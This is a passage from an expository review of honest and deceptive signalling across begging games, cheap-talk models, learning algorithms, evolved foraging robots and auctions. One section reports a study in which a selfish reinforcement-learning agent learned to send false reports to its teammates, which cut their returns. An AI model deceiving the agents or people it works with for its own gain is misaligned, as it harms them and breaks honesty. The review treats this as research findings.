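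When education costs less than 1, a hybrid equilibrium appears in which all able workers and some less able workers buy degrees, and employers trust degrees only some of the time. If half of all workers are able and $e$ is 0.6, half of the less able workers buy degrees and employers trust them 60% of the time. Under the replicator dynamics, the market cycles around this equilibrium, as the begging population does, but best-response learners converge on it. At every cost Wagner tried, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium or the cycles around it than had led to honesty.

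Wagner then offered workers both a cheap and an expensive degree. The expensive one had a level of 1.025, just above the minimum for honesty. This partly answers the worry about Kane and Zollman's random costs, because the honest signal now cost almost as little as it could. The hybrid equilibrium still attracted more starting points than the honest one at every level of the cheap degree. When both degrees were expensive enough for honesty, competition favoured the cheaper one, and best-response learners abandoned the more expensive one altogether.

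Both sets of simulations start from random mixtures, in which many receivers already respond to signals. Communication is less likely to evolve in populations that start without it. In *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling* (2012), Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack started the begging game with 97% of children silent and 97% of parents refusing to give, and divided the remainder evenly among the other strategies. They tried a million random sets of payoffs for each kind of equilibrium. Within 1,000 generations, honesty emerged in 0.27% of the games that allowed it, and the hybrid equilibrium in 1.29%. Silence persisted in 99.96% of the games where silence with no giving was an equilibrium.

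These low rates are consistent with the threshold for signalling. In the starting population, 1% of parents give only after a signal and 1% give only after silence, so signalling makes no difference to what a child receives on average. However, a thousand generations is a short time for a slow escape, and the simulation had no mutation to produce responsive parents.

Harrington and colleagues next replaced the infinite population with 100 or 1,000 individuals on each side, a mutation rate of 1%, and a common selection method in which the best of a small random group reproduces. Honest populations behaved roughly as before, at least when the groups had more than two members, but the hybrid equilibrium collapsed. The selection method is a more likely cause than the population size. The best in each group reproduces whether its lead is large or tiny, and earlier work had shown that populations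 under such a rule cannot settle on a mixture of strategies. If a simulation never shows half-honest begging, its selection rule may therefore be the reason.

### Learners that stop begging

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had two learning programs play the game to avoid listing strategies in advance. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The child could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at a cost of 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing actions at random for the first 50, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each set of payoffs.

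Silence was the child's most common strategy in every case. Depending on the payoffs, the parent mostly kept the resource or mostly gave it without being asked. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. They compared the unprompted giving with behaviour in primates, some of which help care for others' young.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. In each run, the child was either always needy or never needy, so it had no change in need to report, and a parent could learn from its own rewards whether giving was worthwhile. The learners also had no way to represent honest signalling. In the algorithm as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe it, each player chooses based on both players' actions in the previous round. The child's choice does not depend on its need, and the parent's does not depend on the signal the child has just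 sent.

The payoffs would have ruled out honesty even if need had varied. A needy child without the resource has a fitness of 0 in this version, so $a$ is 1. The table lists the three sets of payoffs in the notation above and the share of runs in which each player learned the expected strategy, using the learning settings that worked best.

| $k$ | $b$ | $d$ | $d/k$ | Best for the parent | Child never signals | Parent always acts as expected |
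|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Keep, even if the child is needy | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | Give, even if the child is healthy | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.056 | Give, even if the child is healthy | 82.4% | 48.2% |

Honest signalling requires $d/k$ to lie between $b$ and 1, but it falls outside that range in all three cases. In each case, the parent's best action is the same whether or not the offspring is needy, so the parent has no use for information about need.

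The paper's mathematical argument has a related gap. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi hold the parent's action fixed when they compare the child's payoffs from signalling and from silence, although the purpose of a signal is to change that action. With the action fixed, a costly signal can never benefit the child. In the earlier example, a needy child facing a responsive parent gives up 0.2 to signal and gains 0.7.

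The experiment shows that these learners often fail to drop a costly signal that brings them nothing. In the second case, fewer than half of the children learned never to signal, although their parents nearly always gave anyway. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that a longer period of exploration would have let more children discover the better action. The runs also confirm that a parent who benefits from giving in every state will learn to give without a signal. *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling* had already used genetic algorithms, which evolve strategies through selection and mutation, to find a solution to the game other than mostly honest signalling.

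### Learners with something to report

In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* (2016), Catteeuw and Manderick gave Q-learners information that was missing from the 2025 study. The child saw its own need, which changed at random from game to game, and the parent saw the current signal. A hundred learners met in random pairs until each had played about 10,000 games in each role, choosing a random action 1% of the time throughout. Half of all children were needy. Without the resource, a needy child died, while a healthy child or a parent survived with probability 0.8.

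Honest signalling emerged under these conditions, but only in a small part of the range of costs and relatedness where it was an equilibrium. In most of that range, children stayed silent and parents always gave. Catteeuw and Manderick found that learners became honest where every other equilibrium was worse for somebody, and sometimes where honesty was one of several such undominated equilibria. Learners never became honest where another equilibrium would have made one player better off and neither worse off. So the silent giving in the 2025 study is one of several outcomes of learning, and it depends on the payoffs.

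Half-honest begging also appeared where honesty was not an equilibrium. With a relatedness of 0.25 and a signal that cut the child's survival by a tenth, needy children nearly always signalled, healthy ones did so about half the time, and parents answered about 90% of signals.

These figures are some way from the hybrid equilibrium for the same payoffs, in which about 16% of healthy children signal and parents answer about 62% of signals. Healthy children lied more often than the equilibrium predicts, so often that parents would have earned more by ignoring signals. Parents also answered more often than it predicts, which made lying the better choice for every healthy child.

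A likely reason is that these learners avoid actions whose payoffs vary. A parent that answers a signal always earns the same, while one that ignores it earns more if the child is healthy and less if it is needy. A few needy children in a row can push the parent's estimate for ignoring signals below its estimate for answering them. The parent then answers, and with so little exploration it may take hundreds of games to correct this mistake. Healthy children face the same problem with lying, which has a high payoff unless the parent refuses. The low exploration rate therefore helps keep some children honest, but it also keeps parents answering signals when they would do better to ignore them.

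### The handicap principle and its critics

The case for the handicap principle is that animals with conflicting interests do respond to one another's signals, and a signal cost can make that stable. If a signal costs needy and healthy children the same, the inequalities allow full honesty under a conflict of interest only when that cost is positive. Some field studies have found high costs, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signal costs were high and disappeared when they were low. The small basins of attraction of honest equilibria are compatible with all of this. A population that has become honest will stay honest under small disturbances, and simulations from random starting points are weak evidence about a species whose signals grew out of behaviour that parents already responded to.

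Critics such as Kane and Zollman point to studies of crowing, begging and other displays that failed to find the substantial costs the handicap principle requires. They think this favours hybrid equilibria, which use low-cost signals and are easier to reach. A hybrid equilibrium can look like honest signalling with some noise, so they suggest that biologists check whether individuals differ in how honestly they signal and how readily they respond.

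Another reply goes after the role of cost itself. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) gives a general method for working out which costs keep signals honest, and finds that what an honest signaller pays has no effect on whether honesty is stable. The begging game shows why. Suppose a signal costs a needy child $c_N$ and a healthy child $c_H$. The conditions become

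$$a \ge c_N + kd \quad\text{and}\quad c_H + kd \ge b.$$

In the example, the signal must cost a healthy child at least 0.2, but it need not cost a needy child anything. A needy child could even benefit from the signal, as long as a healthy child would lose by it. On this view, signals are reliable because lying would be costly, so biologists who measure only the costs to honest animals are measuring the wrong thing. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reports experiments with human participants that supported this account over the handicap principle.

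Unequal costs would also weaken the objection that honesty is hard to reach. A needy child starts to signal once parents favour signallers by a margin of $c_N/(a-kd)$, so if $c_N$ is zero, any margin is enough. Kane and Zollman's simulations do not test this case because they give both kinds of child the same signalling cost. Costs do differ between workers in Wagner's model, but an able worker's cost is still at least half of what an honest degree can earn them. The small basins in these studies are therefore those of honest equilibria in which honest signallers bear a cost. If signalling is costly only for liars, signals with little or no observed cost can be fully honest, and a low measured cost cannot by itself distinguish that case from a hybrid equilibrium.

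## Free messages between a biased adviser and a listener

Begging takes effort for a chick, but people can often exaggerate effortlessly. A department head who knows what a project will cost can just as easily ask for a larger budget, and the director who sets the budget knows this. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a speaker can still credibly reveal. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because neither sending them nor lying in them directly makes the sender worse off.

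In their best-known example, an adviser observes a state $x$, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action $y$. The listener's payoff is $-(y-x)^2$ and the adviser's is $-(y-x-b)^2$. The listener wants the action to match the state, while the adviser wants it to be higher by $b$, the adviser's bias. Because the listener's loss is the square of the error, the listener's best reply to a message is the average of the states in which the adviser sends it.

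### Why only coarse messages are credible

If the listener takes every report at face value, an adviser who sees $x$ can report $x+b$ and get the action they want, so full honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive bias.

Now suppose the adviser has only two words, "low" for states below some cut $c$ and "high" for states above it. The listener answers "low" with $c/2$ and "high" with $(1+c)/2$. An adviser who sees a state exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the words, so their ideal action, $c+b$, has to lie halfway between the two answers:

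$$c+b=\frac{1+2c}{4}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad c=\frac12-2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the listener answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.29 would like an action of 0.39. That is 0.24 from the first answer and 0.26 from the second, so the adviser truthfully says "low". A slight exaggeration would benefit this adviser, but the only available lie is "high", which raises the action by half the whole range.

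With more messages, the same calculation shows that each group of states must be wider than the one below it by $4b$. At a bias of 0.1, three groups would need widths of $w$, $w+0.4$ and $w+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even if $w$ is zero, so at most two messages can carry distinct meanings. A bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing.

At a bias of 0.1, the listener's average loss is about 0.083 with no information, 0.031 with the two-word code and zero with full honesty. The adviser's average loss is $b^2=0.01$ higher than the listener's in each case. Both would therefore be better off if the adviser could not lie.

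### Repeated best response

If the present cut is $c$, the listener's answers are $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$, and an adviser with a bias of 0.1 replies with a new cut at

$$c' = \frac{c}{2}+0.15.$$

A cut that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, 0.35, 0.325 and on towards 0.3. The slope is one half, so each round halves the distance to the equilibrium, whether the cut starts above or below it. Exaggeration does not escalate because the listener discounts "high" more as the adviser uses it for more states.

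In another equilibrium, known as babbling, the adviser's words are unrelated to the state and the listener always chooses 0.5. For example, the adviser might say "high" in every state, which makes $c$ zero. Babbling continues if the listener would answer the unused word "low" with 0.5, because the adviser then has no reason to say it. The formula instead moves away from babbling, with next cuts of 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625, because it assumes the listener would answer "low" with 0, as though it came from the lowest possible state.

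*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) builds that assumption into the game. The words have a fixed order that both players must respect, so an unsent "low" can only mean the bottom of the range. If there are enough words, repeated best response then leads from any starting point to the most informative equilibrium. The proof needs a technical condition that the uniform example satisfies.

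Spare words fall out of use, starting with the lowest. With three words, a bias of 0.1 and cutoffs that initially divide the states into equal thirds, both cutoffs fall each round. By the seventh round, the adviser has stopped saying "low" and describes small states as "medium", and the listener understands this.

Semirat and Forges (2025), in *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games*, start from full honesty with a finite number of states. At each step, the adviser switches to a more profitable message for one randomly chosen state, and the listener adjusts. Every run ends at the same equilibrium, whatever the order of the changes. With equally likely states and a constant bias, full honesty does not survive, but the resulting equilibrium is the most informative one that the bias allows and the best for both players.

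### Words that nobody sends

Without a fixed order, the listener's response to an unused word can drift. Kim and Sobel (1995) show in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* how this drift can make the word useful. In their example, two players exchange messages and then each choose an action. Each player earns 2 if both choose the good action, 1 if both choose the bad one, and nothing if their choices differ. At first everyone sends the same word and plays the bad action.

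Players can switch, one at a time and without lowering their payoffs, to a strategy that plays the good action with anyone who sends a different word. Once they have all switched, a newcomer who sends a different word and plays the good action earns 2 instead of 1, and others follow.

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) called a similar device the secret handshake. Mutants carry a costless signal that they recognise in one another. They play the better equilibrium among themselves and the residents' strategy with everyone else, so they invade any evolutionarily stable strategy whose payoff is lower than another's.

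Several results from this period suggest that babbling is fragile. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Evolutionary Stability* (Wärneryd, 1993) found that when interests coincide perfectly and players do not know which role they will have, only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable. *Evolutionary Stability in Games of Communication* (Blume, Kim and Sobel, 1993) extended the case against babbling to games where interests coincide only partly. It proposed a test of whether a set of strategies can resist newcomers, and no set that passes contains the outcome without communication.

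These arguments, however, work only if some word is unused. Wärneryd allowed only pure strategies, but a sender who babbles by choosing words at random leaves none unused. Partial pooling in Lewis's games resists the handshake for the same reason. Kim and Sobel warn that even with an unused word, the escape may be slow, because the path they identify requires one side's answers to change while the other side's behavior stays the same.

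Drift can also unsettle an honest code when interests differ. If the two-word code at a bias of 0.1 gains a spare word, and the listener's answer to it drifts to 0.5, an adviser who sees any state between 0.225 and 0.475 will prefer that answer to the other two. The code is safe only if the answer to the spare word is at most 0.05 or matches an answer already in use.

Kim and Sobel find that play never settles in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Players on one side may drift towards cooperating with anyone who uses a word that no one currently sends. Players on the other side then start to use the word and cheat, and the cooperators go back to cheating. Every efficient outcome recurs forever, but the theory does not determine how much time the population spends at each.

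### Information without an equilibrium

Signals can carry information even when no informative equilibrium exists. Huttegger and colleagues describe an extreme case, studied by Elliott Wagner, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Under the replicator equation, some populations follow a chaotic path that never settles or repeats. Receivers keep adapting as senders change their habits, and the signals remain partly informative.

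Small populations can be honest most of the time even when the game has no honest equilibrium. In another game that Huttegger and colleagues discuss, the state is high with probability 0.4, the receiver wants to match it, and the sender always prefers the high action. The only equilibria are pooling equilibria, in which the sender earns 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. If both switch to honest signalling, the sender earns 0.88 and the receiver 1, but the sender can then earn 1 by lying.

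The gain from honesty, 0.40, is thus much larger than the further gain from lying, 0.12. In a small population with rare mutations, strategies with larger gains spread more reliably, so the population moves from pooling to honesty more readily than from honesty to lying. It spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and 19% in equilibrium. Honesty's advantage fades as the population grows, because selection then acts reliably on small gains too.

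### Two learners in the adviser's game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple reinforcement learners play the Crawford–Sobel game with six equally likely states from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven actions. Like the Q-learners in the begging game, both kept running estimates of what their choices earned, the adviser for each state and the listener for each message. Neither had any other memory of earlier rounds.

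Both learners explored using the logit rule, with a temperature (noise level) that started at 0.1 and halved about every 140,000 rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 pairs of learners at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Every pair converged, usually within a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium.

With six states, a lie must move the report by at least 0.2, so full honesty remains an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. The table shows which codes are possible in theory when the adviser divides the states into adjacent groups. The percentages are the share of the listener's uncertainty about the state that the message removes.

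| Bias | Group sizes in the best code, from lowest states to highest | Information in the best code | Information in the next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2, 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1, 5 | 25% | 0% |
| Above 0.3 | 6 | 0% | none |

When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the next best. They did worse relative to theory where full honesty was possible. They learned full honesty only when the bias was almost zero, and by the time it reached about 0.05 they were using the less informative three-group code, which removes 56% of the uncertainty.

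The adviser's average loss is always the listener's plus $b^2$, so the difference in that loss between two codes does not depend on the bias. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that learners drop to a less informative code when the adviser becomes nearly indifferent between it and the more informative one, but this can't be true of the adviser's average payoff.

The penalty for exaggerating in a particular state shrinks as the adviser's bias, $b$, grows. If the listener believes every report, an adviser who overstates the state by one step loses $0.04-0.4b$ compared with telling the truth, which is 0.02 at a bias of 0.05 and zero at 0.1. At the initial temperature, an adviser facing a penalty of 0.02 would choose the exaggeration 82% as often as the truth. Honesty is a strict equilibrium at a bias of 0.05, but the learners may settle into a coarser code before their choices become precise enough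 to sustain honesty.

Reducing exploration more slowly brought the learned codes closer to the best equilibrium, which supports this reading. Extra words made little difference because the adviser learned to avoid them.

When low states were more likely than high ones, the listener sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the adviser earned more than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. They also liken their results to experiments in which people communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. But one of the two studies they cite, Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found the opposite, as its title indicates.

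Condorelli and Furlan cite mostly negative results for neural networks with conflicting interests. But in 2021 Noukhovitch and colleagues trained networks that communicated despite a bias, in a version of the game where the states lie on a circle.

### Exploration that never stops

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) reached a very different conclusion about stability. Their adviser is also a reinforcement learner, but it never stops exploring. Their listener is rational and always gives the best reply, knowing the adviser's current strategy but not which messages are random trials.

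Exploration can make honest reporting unstable even when the adviser has no bias. If the adviser sends a random message with probability $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise honest, the listener answers a report of $x$ with $(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon/2$, which is closer to the middle than $x$. The adviser can correct for this by reporting a more extreme state. With the 21 states in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the adviser gains by exaggerating near the ends of the range once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 5%. This exaggeration makes the listener still more cautious, and states near the ends merge into groups.

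In 1,000 runs from each starting point, babbling was always replaced by informative messages. The learned codes achieved 98% to 99.5% of the possible gain over babbling. None of the runs that started with full honesty kept it, and they ended at 98.5% to 99.7%. Random messages were very rare by the end of each run, but the groups had formed earlier, when exploration was high. When the temperature fell very slowly to a very low level, the learner nearly always found full honesty.

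Calvano and colleagues prove that no Crawford–Sobel equilibrium is stable for this learner when the bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states and the temperature and $\varepsilon$ are small. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states formed one or more fixed groups that shared messages, while the code for lower states kept changing in a pattern they call an escalator.

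The three-word example shows how an escalator can work. It starts from the two-word code at a bias of 0.1, with "medium" unused. Random trials send "medium" equally often in every state, so the listener answers it with 0.5, and an adviser who sees a state between 0.225 and 0.475 starts to choose it. Repeated best response then lowers both cuts, and five rounds later the adviser no longer chooses "low". Only random trials now produce "low", so the listener answers it with 0.5, and the adviser starts using it again for states in the middle.

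How these studies treat abandoned words therefore helps explain why they disagree. In Gordon and colleagues' model, the listener answers an abandoned "low" with 0, and the adviser has no reason to use it again. Condorelli and Furlan's learners gradually stop exploring, so the listener stops revising its answers to words it no longer hears. Their runs show which codes such learners reach, but not whether those codes would survive if exploration resumed.

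Both players earned more on average under the escalator than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, because the changing code stayed close to full honesty for the lower states. Lowering the temperature more slowly helped when the players' interests coincided, but eventually reduced the adviser's payoff when they did not.

These gains depend on the listener keeping up with every change in the code. Calvano and colleagues also prove results for listeners who learn faster than the adviser, but they expect a slower listener to receive less information. The adviser would then exploit answers that the listener was already abandoning, and the cycles might grow or collapse into babbling.

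## Robots that evolved to hide food from one another

An adviser in the Crawford–Sobel game reveals information only through messages, but an animal that finds food also reveals its location by staying there, whether or not it benefits from company. Biologists call such unintended information a cue, and reserve "signal" for behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, bred simulated robots in a setting where a cue revealed the location of food, and tracked how the cue changed under selection.

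### The arena

Ten robots at a time spent one minute searching for food in an arena three metres square. Food and poison stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath. It gained one point per twentieth of a second at the food and lost points at the same rate at the poison. Each robot also had a ring of blue lights, which the others could see through all-round cameras. Shining these lights did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so newcomers could push a feeding robot away.

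A small neural network steered each robot and switched its light on or off. The robot's genome encoded the network's 33 connection strengths in eight bits each. Each population had 100 groups of ten robots. After ten trials, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots supplied the genomes for the next generation, which the researchers divided into groups at random. Pairs of genomes recombined with probability 0.2, and each bit mutated with probability 0.01, so about 7% of genomes had no mutations. Mitri and colleagues ran 20 populations for 500 generations, starting from random genomes.

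### From cue to concealment

In a first experiment, the robots could not control their blue lights, which shone at random half the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, the corner with the food became the bluest part of the arena, and they evolved to approach blue light.

Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed about the food's location by dividing each robot's view into quarters and ranking them by brightness. Their index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in a quarter of any rank, and 1 if the food's quarter always has the same rank. For example, the index is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time and in each of the other three equally often.

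In the main experiment, the neural network controlled the light, so the robots' use of it could evolve. The robots again began by shining about half the time everywhere, so their light indicated where the food was once they gathered there. This starting point was not an honest equilibrium, because a robot could gain by turning off its light at the food as soon as others followed the light. The experiment therefore shows how selection acts on an unintended cue, not how an honest equilibrium breaks down.

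The table lists the measured steps of the process. Attraction ranges from −1, if robots always avoid a blue light, to 1, if they always approach it.

| Step | Measurement | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Robots gather at the food with their lights on | Information rises to a peak of 0.12 | Up to 16 |
| Robots evolve to approach blue light | Attraction rises | Up to 36 |
| Crowding makes it costly to shine at the food | Light near the food falls from 50% of the time to about 12% | Below the rate near poison after 52 |
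| Blue light becomes less informative | Information falls sharply | 16 to 46 |
| Robots respond less to blue light | Attraction falls, and averages 0.06 after generation 36, against 0.2 with random light | 36 to 200 |
| Shining at the food costs less | Selection against it is weaker when attraction is weaker | Over the whole run |
| Mutation balances the remaining selection | Information stays low but above zero | After about 50 to 100 |

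The evidence is weakest for the link between attraction and selection. The correlation between them averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

A simple calculation shows why such a loop preserves some information. Suppose that mutation turns dark robots into shining ones at a rate $\mu$ of 0.001 per generation, and that shining at the food reduces a robot's reproductive success by a fixed amount $s$ of 0.1. The share of shining robots, $x$, settles where selection removes as many as mutation adds:

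$$s\,x=\mu, \quad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{\mu}{s}=1\%.$$

Now suppose that robots respond to light only to the extent that others shine at the food, so that the cost is $s\,x$. Then

$$s\,x^2=\mu, \quad\text{so}\quad x=\sqrt{\mu/s}=10\%.$$

Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold would cut the share of shining robots a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second. Mitri and colleagues reduced both the mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. The share of time robots emitted light near the food fell by only a third, from 12% to 8%. Information and attraction did not change significantly, because the robots also became better at finding the food and gathered there more densely.

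The fall is smaller than even the second calculation predicts, but 250 generations may have been too few. When the fitness penalty for shining shrinks along with its frequency, each halving of the frequency takes twice as long as the one before. The 8% average may also be misleading, because the standard deviation was 24 percentage points, which is possible only if most of the light came from a minority that shone nearly all the time. The result is compatible with a balance between mutation and selection, but it does not establish that mutation alone maintains the remaining light.

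In the last ten generations of the main experiment, about 61% of the robots never emitted light at the food, while 11% did so more than half the time. This mixture resembles the hybrid equilibrium in the begging game, but equal payoffs sustain that equilibrium, whereas Mitri and colleagues attribute the variation among the robots to mutation and weak selection.

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), an earlier study of the same kind of robots, called this behaviour deceptive because the robots lit up away from the food and others still approached the light. The later measurements suggest concealment instead. Each robot emitted less light at the food than elsewhere, but so many robots gathered there that blue light still weakly indicated where the food was.

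Even so, groups did 4.7% worse with lights than without them. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored almost nothing. But by the thesis's figures, those robots would lower the average by only about 2%, so they probably account for less than half of the loss.

### What made the lights reliable

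In their 2007 study, Floreano and colleagues had already found conditions in which the lights helped. They formed groups of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and bred from either the best individuals or all the members of the best groups. In three of the four combinations, robots with lights scored between 7% and 17% higher than robots without them. Lights lowered scores only among unrelated robots that competed as individuals. Clones share all their genes, so a gene for shining at the food benefits copies of itself when other robots follow the light. When whole groups compete, attracting others to the food improves a robot's own chance of reproducing. Floreano and colleagues also transferred evolved networks to physical robots, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

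Even robots with aligned interests did not always evolve the best code. When groups of clones competed, robots in 12 of the 20 populations shone their lights mainly near the food and usually approached blue light. In the other eight, they shone their lights mainly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots using the poison code scored about 24% lower, but no population switched codes during the last 200 generations. Changing only where the robots shone their lights, or only how they responded to light, would have ruined communication, as in Lewis's games. In the other two treatments where lights helped, robots signalled poison much less consistently, and four populations switched to the food code.

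To see whether partial relatedness would help, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, formed groups of eight with different numbers of clones and again selected the best individuals. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot that sees a light is a clone of the robot that produced it. In a group of six clones and two unrelated robots, this is

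$$\frac{6}{8}\times\frac{5}{7}\approx 0.54.$$

They tested five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each. They measured reliability in the same way as information, but only at moments when a robot could see some blue light. Reliability increased with relatedness (correlation 0.58). Foraging scores also rose until relatedness reached 0.75, then levelled off.

A control experiment with robots that could not see blue light supports the explanation. Relatedness did not significantly affect their scores, so it did not simply make robots better foragers. Among unrelated robots, the light was a more reliable cue in these blind populations than in populations that could see it. Because no robot could respond to the light, there was no selection pressure to suppress the cue.

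The rule behind these results goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A behaviour that costs one individual $c$ and gives another a benefit $b$ spreads if

$$r\,b>c,$$

where $r$ is their relatedness. If attracting one more robot cost the signaller 2 points and gave the newcomer 6, for example, shining at the food would spread when relatedness exceeded one third. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with simulated foraging robots. As *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the work, related robots evolved to push large tokens together at their own expense, while unrelated robots pushed small tokens alone, and the results matched the rule quantitatively.

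Relatedness made signals more reliable even though shining carried no penalty in the main runs. Reliability still rose with relatedness when Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each moment of shining. When there was no penalty, the total amount of light was a poor guide to reliability, because robots could shine often in the wrong places. Biologists who judge honesty by counting signals could be misled in the same way.

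There is related evidence from bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that, in a selection experiment, their signalling declined as relatedness fell.

Someone training robots can apply the equivalent remedies by giving every robot the same network or rewarding the team as a whole. Both change the payoffs so that a robot no longer gains by hiding the food, but neither ensures that training will find a cooperative outcome. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* paired simulated robots with their own clones in a stag hunt, where hunting the larger prey requires a partner. Only 4 of 30 populations that started by hunting hares evolved to cooperate.

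### Later experiments with evolved and trained agents

According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, most later work on evolving communication in robot teams has aimed to design useful communication automatically. The agents in this work usually share a goal. One such experiment, *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), shows what happens to a cue when no agent benefits from hiding it. A sender could see which of five sites on a circle had food, and then meet a receiver at a nest. Both agents' success depended on how long the receiver spent at the right site. The sender could vary the strength of its signal, which would have been enough to identify the site.

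None of the 40 populations relied on signal strength. Senders reached the nest sooner when the food was nearby, and receivers began to use the time of arrival, the length of the signal or both. An average of 1.4 generations after arrival times began to vary with the food's location, scores rose above the maximum possible without communication. When Bernard and colleagues made senders move at a constant speed, populations learned to use signal strength and eventually scored higher (0.51 against 0.47), but communication took 42 times as long to emerge. An unintended cue can therefore make communication emerge sooner but result in a less efficient code.

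Conflict also appears among agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained simulated robot teams to maximise their combined reward. In one task, six agents explored a grid and earned rewards for entering cells that none of them had visited. A separate network trained to decode the agents' messages showed that the messages accurately reported where the agents had been.

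Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with a selfish one, trained to maximize only its own reward, and stopped training the others. The selfish agent learned to send false reports about the area it had covered, which led the others to leave more unvisited cells for it. Its average return was 104, compared with 46 when it could not send messages, and the others' average return fell from 59 to 46. Messages also more than doubled the selfish agent's return in two other tasks, one with a different grid and one where 16 agents had to avoid blocking one another's paths. Messages made no difference when the agents worked in separate areas and had nothing to compete for.

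The advantage disappeared when the rest of the team resumed learning. In the exploration task, the selfish agent's return fell to 33, less than it had earned without messages, while the others recovered to 61. This result depends on the order of training, because the team adapted to a liar that had already learned its strategy. In the foraging experiments, however, signals and responses evolved together, and the robots never completely stopped revealing the food or following the light. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the equilibria of joint learning to future work.

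## Truthful bidding in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An honest bid equals the bidder's value, the most the item is worth to that bidder. Unlike the robots, which hid food because revealing it lost them points, a bidder never gains by hiding this value, but learners can still fail to become honest.

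William Vickrey showed in 1961 that no bid in a second-price auction does better than bidding one's true value. Let $v$ be a bidder's value and $m$ the highest rival bid. A winner pays $m$, so the bid affects only whether the bidder wins. If $m$ is below $v$, winning earns $v-m$, and a bid of $v$ wins. If $m$ is above $v$, winning would lose $m-v$, and a bid of $v$ avoids that loss. If $m$ equals $v$, winning and losing are both worth zero. Bidding $v$ is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another bid and does better against some rival bids.

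A false bid lowers the bidder's payoff only when $m$ falls between that bid and $v$. Suppose bids are whole numbers, a bidder values the item at 10, and rivals never bid above 7. Every bid of 8 or more then earns the same payoff, so a learner that compares payoffs has no reason to move from 8 to 10. These ties also allow drift, as with the shop's unused threat.

### A losing bidder that stops learning

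*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two programs that bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions. Each is a no-regret learner, so its long-run average payoff is at least that of the best fixed bid in hindsight. Both use multiplicative weights, a method that gives every possible bid a weight, picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight, and after each auction raises the weight of each bid according to what it would have earned. Neither program may bid above its own value.

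Suppose the values are 10 and 6 and all bids start with equal weight.

1. For the weaker bidder, no bid ever earns more than 6 does, so the probability of bidding 6 never falls below its initial 1/7.
2. The stronger bidder therefore faces a bid of 6 at least once in every seven auctions on average. In those auctions a bid of 7 earns 4, a bid of 6 earns 2 on average because of the tie, and lower bids earn nothing. Bids of 6 or less lose weight so quickly that the stronger bidder makes only a limited number of them, however long the series lasts.
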